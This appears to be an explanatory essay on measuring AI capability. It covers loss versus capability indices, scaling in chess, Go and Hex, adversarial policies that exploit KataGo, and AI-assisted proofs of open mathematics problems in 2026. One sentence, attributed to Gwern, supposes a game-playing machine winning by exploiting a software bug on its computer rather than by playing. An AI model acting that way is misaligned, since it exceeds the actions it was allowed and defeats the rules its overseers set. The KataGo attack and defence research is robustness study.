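Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

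That stage can matter more than pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. These appear to be ECI scores. If so, the gap is slightly wider than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their release dates and their base models' loss. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall, so about half of the progress happened without any improvement in loss. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or other data, which weakens the objection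 that OpenAI's chart merely reflects a growing share of code in training.

If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Developers could also cheat on the cap. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still support a cap as one measure among several.

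Loss and capability have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. The 2026 break appears in loss but not in ECI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's proposed explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss doesn't measure this gain, because it is calculated one token at a time on text the model didn't write.

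Loss is also hard to interpret because it averages over easy and hard tokens. In a worked solution of 1,000 tokens, one token might state the result of a difficult deduction. If a model learns to make that deduction, the token's probability might rise from 1 to 90 per cent, which would lower the loss by ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045. The loss would fall just as much if the model didn't learn the deduction but gave every token a 0.45 per cent higher probability in relative terms, for instance by learning how programmers use spacing.

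Small falls in prediction error near the floor, the lowest error any model could reach, could therefore come from improvements in the hardest reasoning, or have almost nothing to do with it. A model close to the floor isn't necessarily close to the limit of ability, and nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's code. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of prediction error.

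Language models can have lower prediction error than people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token of web text. People did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. That model was far worse than people at most reasoning, so beating people at prediction is evidently not enough for general intelligence.

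Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text perfectly could take more skill than writing it. Suppose a page gives the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but the predictor has to factor the product. A scientist writes down a result after running the experiment, while the predictor has to work it out from the description of the method. Human text therefore doesn't limit a predictor to human ability. Training may still not reach a higher level, because tokens this hard to predict are rare and some of them, like the prime factors, may take more computation than any machine can do.

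### Altman's logarithm and the price of a fixed score

Altman's rule that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources can now be tested, but the result depends on the unit used. The table shows the effect of each tenfold increase in compute. The last two rows use effective compute and assume it grows tenfold a year.

| Unit of intelligence | Gain from each tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| Fall in loss | Smaller each time, with a limit |
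| Percentage cut in avoidable loss | 11 per cent each time, if *α* = 0.05 |
| ECI | About 17 points |
| Time horizon | About ten times as long |

Altman's rule holds exactly in the second row. Taking logarithms of the scaling law gives −ln(*L* − *E*) = *α* ln *C* − ln *a*, so each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, −ln(*L* − *E*) rises by the same amount. The rule also fits ECI, whose frontier trend Ivanov gives as 16.6 points a year. It fails for the plain fall in loss, which has a maximum, and for time horizons, which have grown in proportion to effective compute. Altman doesn't name a unit, so his rule reflects a choice of scale as much as a finding about returns.

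The falling price of AI offsets some of the cost of each step. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that was much faster than the average.

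Epoch AI's example of a 13-fold annual fall in cost concerns running models, and training may get cheaper more slowly. If training costs fell as fast, a developer could get ten times the effective compute for the same money after about eleven months. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Combined with the 1.5-fold annual gain in hardware per dollar that Genewein and colleagues estimate, that rate would give ten times the effective compute for the same money in a little over two years.

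## Chess and Go programs

A chess program first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, and a Go program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Both games therefore have a longer record of machines improving beyond human level than language models do. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, but a chess program can be tested against ever stronger opponents until both sides play perfectly.

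### The Elo rating

Chess federations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. The gap between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so the expected score is the average number of points per game. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten, so a player who leads by 400 points should score 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91 per cent, and one who leads by 800 should score 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99 per cent.

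Like ECI scores, Elo ratings have no true zero, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. Differences between ratings are meaningful, because a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent anywhere on the scale.

The system also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where this is false and ratings predict nothing. The assumption turned out to fail in Go too, though less obviously.

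### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second and judging them by rules people had written. For some years afterwards, a strong player and a program together could play better than the program alone. Eventually, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, even Magnus Carlsen's help would have made a program play worse.

Go took longer because it offers far more moves per turn and nobody could write good rules for judging a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions with neural networks, at first from human games. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games. It started with a network that played at random and added a search that looked several moves ahead. The search found better moves than the network would alone, the network learned to imitate them, and the improved network then guided a better search.

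*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports that AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after less than 24 hours of training on many chips. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its better judgement made up for searching nearly a thousand times fewer positions.

| Year | Program | Game | Result or rating |
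|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Chess | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Go | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1; rated 3,739 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Go | Beat Ke Jie 3–0; rated 4,858 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go | Rated 5,185 |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | Chess | Beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses |
| 2020 | KataGo | Go | Over 700 points above its June 2019 version |
| 2026 | Stockfish 19 | Chess | Up to 44 points above Stockfish 18 |

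The Go ratings are DeepMind's own, and nobody can compare them with chess ratings because the two groups of players never meet.

Chess programs kept improving after they had surpassed every human player. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over version 15, and versions 17, 18 and 19 gained up to 46, 46 and 44 over their predecessors. If those gains add up, version 19 should score about 75 per cent against version 15. Some of the improvement is in efficiency, since Stockfish 17 can analyse a game about as well as version 14 while taking a sixth of the time.

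People have improved much less than programs. The record chess rating for a person rose from 2,851 in 1999 (Kasparov) to 2,882 in 2014 (Carlsen). Lists based on games between programs rate Stockfish above 3,600, although so few people play these programs that the two scales may no longer be comparable. Go professionals have learned from the machines. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined millions of professional moves and found that the quality of the moves rose after AlphaGo appeared.

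### How much strength compute buys

Jones measured how playing strength depends on compute in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex is well suited for this purpose because its rules are simple and the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training, and had them play about 700 million games.

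On every board, strength followed the same S-shaped curve. With very little compute, the programs played at random. Beyond a certain point, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the curve flattened at perfect play. There were no sudden jumps that might have marked the discovery of a key idea.

On the rising part of the curve, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the same figure arises in a simple game where each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps training finds strategies in much the same way, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

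A program can also use compute during the game to search further ahead. Jones found that with ten times as much training, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, appears to follow it too. According to an estimate on KataGo's website, each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 rating points, which is about 500 to 830 for a tenfold increase. The site also has a warning that its ratings may be slightly inflated because KataGo's networks play only each other.

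These results resemble Altman's rule, in that each tenfold increase in resources adds a fixed number of Elo points. Elo is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning, so a straight line in Elo is a power law in playing strength, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out. In Jones's experiment, ten times the compute added 500 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 18. Returns to compute are therefore diminishing when measured in Elo but increasing when measured in odds.

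### Perfect play

Chess, Go and Hex have no dice or hidden cards, and every game must end. In any such game, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. A perfect player always gets at least the best result that can be forced from the position, whatever the opponent does.

Jones's best Hex programs reached this ceiling on a 9 × 9 board, matching a program that plays perfectly after a little under three hours of training on one graphics card. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that held up to 19 × 19, the same card would need nearly 100,000 years to reach the ceiling there.

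Most experts believe perfect play in chess leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. Suppose they are right, and a perfect player faces programs that draw most games but sometimes make a losing mistake.

| Games the program loses | Perfect player's score | Perfect player's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.5 |

A program that cuts its losses against a perfect player from 10 per cent of games to 1 per cent gains only about 31 Elo points. However much compute it then uses, it can gain at most another 3.5.

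Stockfish's gains of 44 to 50 points per version would be much smaller if its test games began from the normal starting position. Top programs nearly always draw from that position, so Stockfish's developers start test games from openings that favour one side. Each program plays both sides of an opening, and the better one wins more of these pairs. The developers have in effect written a harder test, as Epoch AI must do to keep its index rising.

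The distance between the best programs and perfect play is hard to estimate. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan put the rating of a perfect chess player at about 3,600, by extending the trend in which higher-rated players make smaller mistakes. Programs have passed 3,600 on their own rating lists, so either the estimate was too low or the scales differ. The many draws between top chess programs suggest that they are close to perfect play, but two programs with the same blind spots would also draw. Go programs must be further from perfect play, because doubling their speed still adds 150 points to their rating, and a nearly perfect player would not gain that much.

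### Games at odds

Another way to measure a program's lead is to make it start with a disadvantage. In chess, the stronger player removes one of their own pieces before the game begins. In Go, the weaker player places extra stones on the board.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned the same way as AlphaZero, has versions trained for odds games, in which one side starts with a handicap. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which Leela played grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Each player had 15 minutes per game, plus ten seconds per move.

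Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots, describes a harder test in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Leela started each game without one of its rooks, against players rated from 1,900 to 2,463 who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, while moving at blitz speed and playing up to 12 games at once. Everyone who beat it played with an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, measured against Stockfish's choices, and some players lost with over 90 per cent.

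Kaufman estimates that at this slow pace a rook is a fair handicap against an international master rated about 2,400, and a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600. The machine does better with less time. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela started without a rook and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to beat the program over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won 20 to 14. Kaufman is sure that the program would do noticeably worse with each minute added to the time limit.

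Skill makes up for a missing piece only if the opponent makes mistakes. In 2023, Kaufman noted in the forum thread *LeelaKnightOdds* that most of the bot's losses when giving up a knight were to full-strength Stockfish, a pairing he called "ridiculous". A player who is a knight down will almost certainly lose against perfect play, however intelligent that player is.

If every move in such a position loses against a perfect opponent, all the moves are equally good by the standard of perfect play, so that standard can't help a program choose between them. To win, the program must choose the move that its particular opponent is most likely to answer badly. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often gives away more pawns to do so. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this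 to rock-paper-scissors, where random choices can't lose in the long run but can't take advantage of a predictable opponent either.

A program can keep getting better at beating fallible opponents after it has stopped gaining against perfect ones. Kaufman expects the odds bots to improve much faster than is possible in standard chess.

In Go, the gap between the best person and the best program seems surprisingly small by this measure. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values two stones at about 17 points of territory. Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4.5 points with an opening that quickly filled much of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points in a game with little fighting, according to Hong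 Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not search during his turns. But KataGo's lead of many hundreds of Elo points, which would make an even match hopeless for him, was equivalent to a handicap of only about two stones.

### How weak players beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Go programs ordinarily learn by playing themselves, but these adversaries repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and could use its network to predict its replies.

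The best adversary used about 14 per cent as much training compute as KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a setting that plays far better than the best humans, yet the adversary lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

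Extra search helped only a little. With ten million search steps per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games. One author, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. He won even after giving it nine extra stones.

The adversary's 97 per cent score against KataGo implies an Elo rating about 600 points higher than KataGo's. But amateurs beat the adversary, professionals beat amateurs, and KataGo beats professionals, so no set of ratings can fit all these results. KataGo's rating predicts its results well against similar programs and in ordinary play against humans, but not against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

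Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the ring positions that KataGo's developers had already added to its training. For the second, they put a program through nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and the program learned to stop it. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the old design caused the weakness. The table shows how often a newly trained adversary beat each program when the program used 65,536 search steps per move.

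| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Each of the first two defences worked well against the attacks used in its training and made new attacks require more computation. One new adversary beat the nine-round program 81 per cent of the time when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4 per cent of the time when it used 4,096. All the defended programs were still easier to trick than a person, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face moves that expose its weaknesses.

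KataGo switched its training to transformers in August 2026. Transformers are stronger in ordinary play, but the vision transformer's results give little reason to expect the switch alone to remove the weakness.

### Skill that people can follow

In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, David Manheim distinguishes two possible kinds of superintelligence. The first is bounded. It does what people do, but better, and people can still mostly follow it. The second can grow until people cannot understand its actions. Manheim gives chess as an example of the first, since a good player can watch AlphaZero's games and see what it is doing. He is less sure about AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which astonished professionals, but thinks it may have been a new style that people could learn.

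The writer Gwern replied that some chess is already beyond understanding. Computers have solved endgames with few pieces by checking every possible move, and some solutions reach checkmate only after 50 moves that no one can explain. Manheim answered that these solutions come from exhaustive search rather than greater intelligence. The difference matters for problems with far more possibilities, such as designing a virus. A more intelligent machine could find good solutions that people can't if those solutions resemble AlphaGo's move, but if they resemble the endgames, it would have to check more possibilities than it ever could.

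People may be able to follow a machine's methods and still have no chance against it. Another commenter pointed out that a person from the sixteenth century could probably learn how a nuclear bomb works, but sixteenth-century Britain would still lose a war against the modern United States. Understanding many of the games they lost to computers hasn't helped chess players win.

The record in both games is strong evidence that performance need not level off near the best human level when the information is complete and anyone can check the result. Chollet could fairly call it evidence about skill rather than intelligence, because volunteers have generated more than 100 million training games for KataGo since 2020, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. This was possible because the rules of Go are fixed and fully known, so a computer can simulate a game exactly and determine who won,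 whereas no such simulator exists for a company or a hospital.

Fixed rules also limit what a program can do with its skill. KataGo can only place a stone or pass, however strong it becomes. Gwern notes that outside the abstract game, chess exists only in particular versions, such as a program on a computer. A machine that could act on that computer might win by exploiting a software bug before its opponent had moved a piece.

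## Open mathematical problems solved in 2026

Chess and Go programs can play endless practice games, but research offers nothing similar, and there is a reasonable argument that AI progress should slow down there. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and then from exercises with known answers, where it is rewarded for answering correctly. Unsolved problems have no known answers to check against, so a model that had learned everything people know would have nothing left to learn from. If this is right, scores should rise quickly on school and university mathematics and level off at unsolved problems, and more computation won't help much.

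Mathematics is a good place to test the argument because mathematicians keep lists of problems that nobody has solved. The columnist Mukunda (2026) recalls in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that three years earlier OpenAI was describing its models as good at grade-school mathematics. In 2026, AI systems settled problems that had been open for 87, about 90 and 167 years.

### Hard to find, easy to check

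People can recognise a correct answer that nobody knew beforehand, but the argument rests on the assumption that they can't. For example, someone who has forgotten the code to a padlock can still test any guess in a second.

One example is the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about maps that move points by formulas built from addition and multiplication. One such map sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²). Another map of the same kind undoes it by subtracting the square of the first coordinate from the second. A map's Jacobian determinant is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks areas near each point. For the first map, this factor is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that any map whose factor is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone by another map of the same kind.

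A map that keeps the factor constant but sends two different points to the same place would disprove this, since no map could send that place back to both. Blind search is hopeless because there are infinitely many formulas. Algebra software can check a candidate with some calculus and substitution.

A person can check an answer without understanding where it came from. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, used AI to help him understand the disproof.

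### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The main one is:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* (nu) is the viscosity, or friction, and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side is the sum of the forces on it, so the equation is Newton's second law applied to a fluid.

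In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. The alternative is a "blow-up", in which the speed somewhere grows without bound in a finite time. A single example of a blow-up would settle the question, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The institute's official wording allows four ways to win. Versions A and B require a proof that flows always stay smooth, while C and D require a proof that a smooth outside force can produce a blow-up.

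The difficult part is keeping the outside force *f* smooth. It is easy to choose a flow whose speed grows to infinity, put it into the equation and solve for *f*. Usually *f* becomes infinite too, which shows only that an infinite force can produce infinite speed. For *f* to stay smooth, the other terms in the equation must become enormous and almost cancel. For example, if the acceleration is 1,000,003 units and pressure and friction supply 1,000,000 of them, the outside force has to supply only 3.

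Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already solved most of the problem without AI. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, they built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow, and combined them into a cascade that blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth functions can be rough. For example, the waves sin *x*, (sin 2*x*)/2, (sin 3*x*)/3 and so on are all smooth, but their sum is a sawtooth with sudden jumps. The pair had not found a cascade whose total force stayed smooth.

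OpenAI's system found a blow-up with a smooth force. Its flow is a vortex that starts from rest, spirals inward and stretches long and thin. The core speeds up without limit as it shrinks, but the energy stays finite. Energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed, so if the speed doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the energy in the core halves. The large terms cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force, so the blow-up establishes versions C and D.

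OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company heard a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, and it set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The model ran as many agents, organised in groups. Agents could message others in their group, search a stored copy of the internet and run code. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others looked for a blow-up.

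Nearly 100 agents first settled an easier question, showing in about 50 hours that a fluid with no viscosity can blow up without any outside force. Staff then moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them this result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents completed the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

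The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, enough to fill roughly a million books. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and Codex. They announced a blow-up for fluids without viscosity under an outside force 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their Codex sessions. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models.

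A hint of this kind would make the 88 hours less impressive. The argument about answer keys would still fail, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had no verified proof of a Navier–Stokes blow-up for a model to copy.

OpenAI's result still requires an external force on the fluid. Whether a fluid with viscosity can blow up without one is a separate question. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Tao described an AI-assisted proof of this in November as readable but incomplete.

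### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100 and 50,847,534 up to a billion. A standard formula estimates the second figure to within about 1,700. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a limit on the error of such estimates. For primes up to a billion, the limit is about 26,000, and it grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

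On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x* to roughly *x*^*θ* for some fixed *θ* below 1, whereas the full hypothesis would lower *θ* to one-half. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Mathematicians had long expected even this version to need new concepts, but the proof needed none. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques contributed to the proof, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

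Six weeks later Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers.

Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that has each solution as a zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution is repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Repeated zeros can be detected with derivatives, because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. For example, (*x* − 3)² and its derivative 2(*x* − 3) are both zero at 3. But a whole number has no derivative, so the method doesn't carry over to ordinary primes.

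Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetitions with a chain of "theta lifts", operations from another part of number theory that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Alpöge writes that he steered the work to the right setting, and that Claude then proposed a chain of length √*X* for a sum over primes up to *X*. For primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand lifts, each replacing one repetition. He singles out this proposal as the line that would astonish other mathematicians, and says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

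The proof is 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. It also proves a generalisation to primes in sequences with a fixed step, such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Lean requires every step of a proof in full detail, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. People used to translate proofs into Lean code themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how, in 2021, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked volunteers to check a complicated new proof this way. AI models now write Lean code too.

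Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any such proof. The table gives the answers for the Riemann hypothesis, taken from the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
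| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement, and not a different one? | Two independent tools found an exact match |
| Could it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several separately written checkers accepted it |

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these checkers checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. That checker has itself been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Once someone has written a proof in the right form, the solution to a problem that had been open for 167 years can therefore be checked in minutes.

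Proofs in ordinary prose take much longer to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo wrote without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

A Lean check also covers only the Lean code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem still holds, but readers of the written proof are not following the argument the computer checked.

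### Practice and search without known answers

A model can be trained to solve problems without anyone knowing the solutions beforehand, if a program can check its attempts. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. As a hypothetical example, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would produce about ten proofs that pass the check in a thousand tries. After training on those, it might succeed five times in a hundred, which would bring slightly harder problems within reach. AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way, using the rules of the game to determine which attempts had succeeded.

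A proof checker also makes long searches worthwhile. If each attempt independently has one chance in 10,000 of working, 10,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one success. Researchers can run them all and keep whatever passes the checker. Otherwise, they would have no quick way to find a correct proof among 10,000 plausible arguments, nearly all of them wrong.

Neither method works if the chance of success is practically zero, because the model has no successes to learn from and no feasible number of attempts will produce one. Solving easier problems along the way helps. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem without viscosity before they solved the full version, and Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins with one of OpenAI's October results.

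Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes much of AI research. OpenAI's September effort covered every open prize problem and solved one, so AI could have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky argues that this is a less likely explanation for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had for decades named it as the result that would signal very advanced AI.

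### Insight or persistence

The results don't settle whether the machines think more deeply than mathematicians or just try more things and know more mathematics. There is plenty of evidence that their knowledge is broad. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On a first look, Tao found that it uses much of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands programme, a vast set of conjectures that connect number theory with the study of symmetry. Few people, if any, know all of this well. A model trained on most published mathematics can try combinations of ideas that a specialist in one field would never think of.

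Alpöge's account is the best evidence of insight. He says there were tens of moments as surprising as the √*X* suggestion. He works for the company that makes Claude, and his tone is very enthusiastic, but he knows better than anyone what he contributed himself.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is less sure how to divide the credit. Alpöge has been unusually good at getting new theorems out of AI, and Persiflage doesn't know how much of this comes from his skill and how much from access to better models and more compute, "but surely some of both". Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine notes that Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's 377 results came from a single prompt each.

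Genewein and colleagues left open whether large groups of similar models can work well together on one problem. In the Navier–Stokes search, ten thousand agents produced a proof after sending 2.7 million messages. But OpenAI reports no comparison with the same number of agents working separately, so the messages may have mattered less than the number of attempts.

If the models are mainly recombining old ideas, their progress in mathematics could slow once they have tried the fruitful combinations. Such a slowdown would be hard to predict, since experts wrongly thought the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was beyond the reach of existing ideas. The models' breadth and persistence explain most of what is publicly known about these proofs, and were enough to solve problems that every mathematician who tried had failed to solve.

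### Forecasts and benchmarks

In August 2026, after Claude had made progress on a related problem, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date for a solution was still in the 2040s in July and was 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Claude did no better, giving a probability of 0.05 per cent for a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

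Open problems can test the argument about answer keys, but benchmarks can't. Even a perfect score on the very hard problems in FrontierMath wouldn't refute the argument, because the people who wrote those problems know the answers. There is no limit to how many open problems a system could solve, but they don't form a scale, since nobody can say how many of OpenAI's 377 results would equal a solution to the Riemann hypothesis.

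### P versus NP

The most famous open problem in computer science is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most researchers believe that the two differ. If they do, some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no method that solves every case quickly, and a checker alone won't be enough to solve them.

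In December 2026 Quanta Magazine reported two proofs of a related conjecture, VP versus VNP, which concerns formulas instead of general computation. A two-by-two table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* has a determinant, *ad* − *bc*, and a permanent, *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each formula has about 2.4 quintillion terms, but a shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The conjecture says that the number of steps needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

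The original problem is still open, and experts disagree about how long it will stay open. After a run of AI results in the field in November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. He stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

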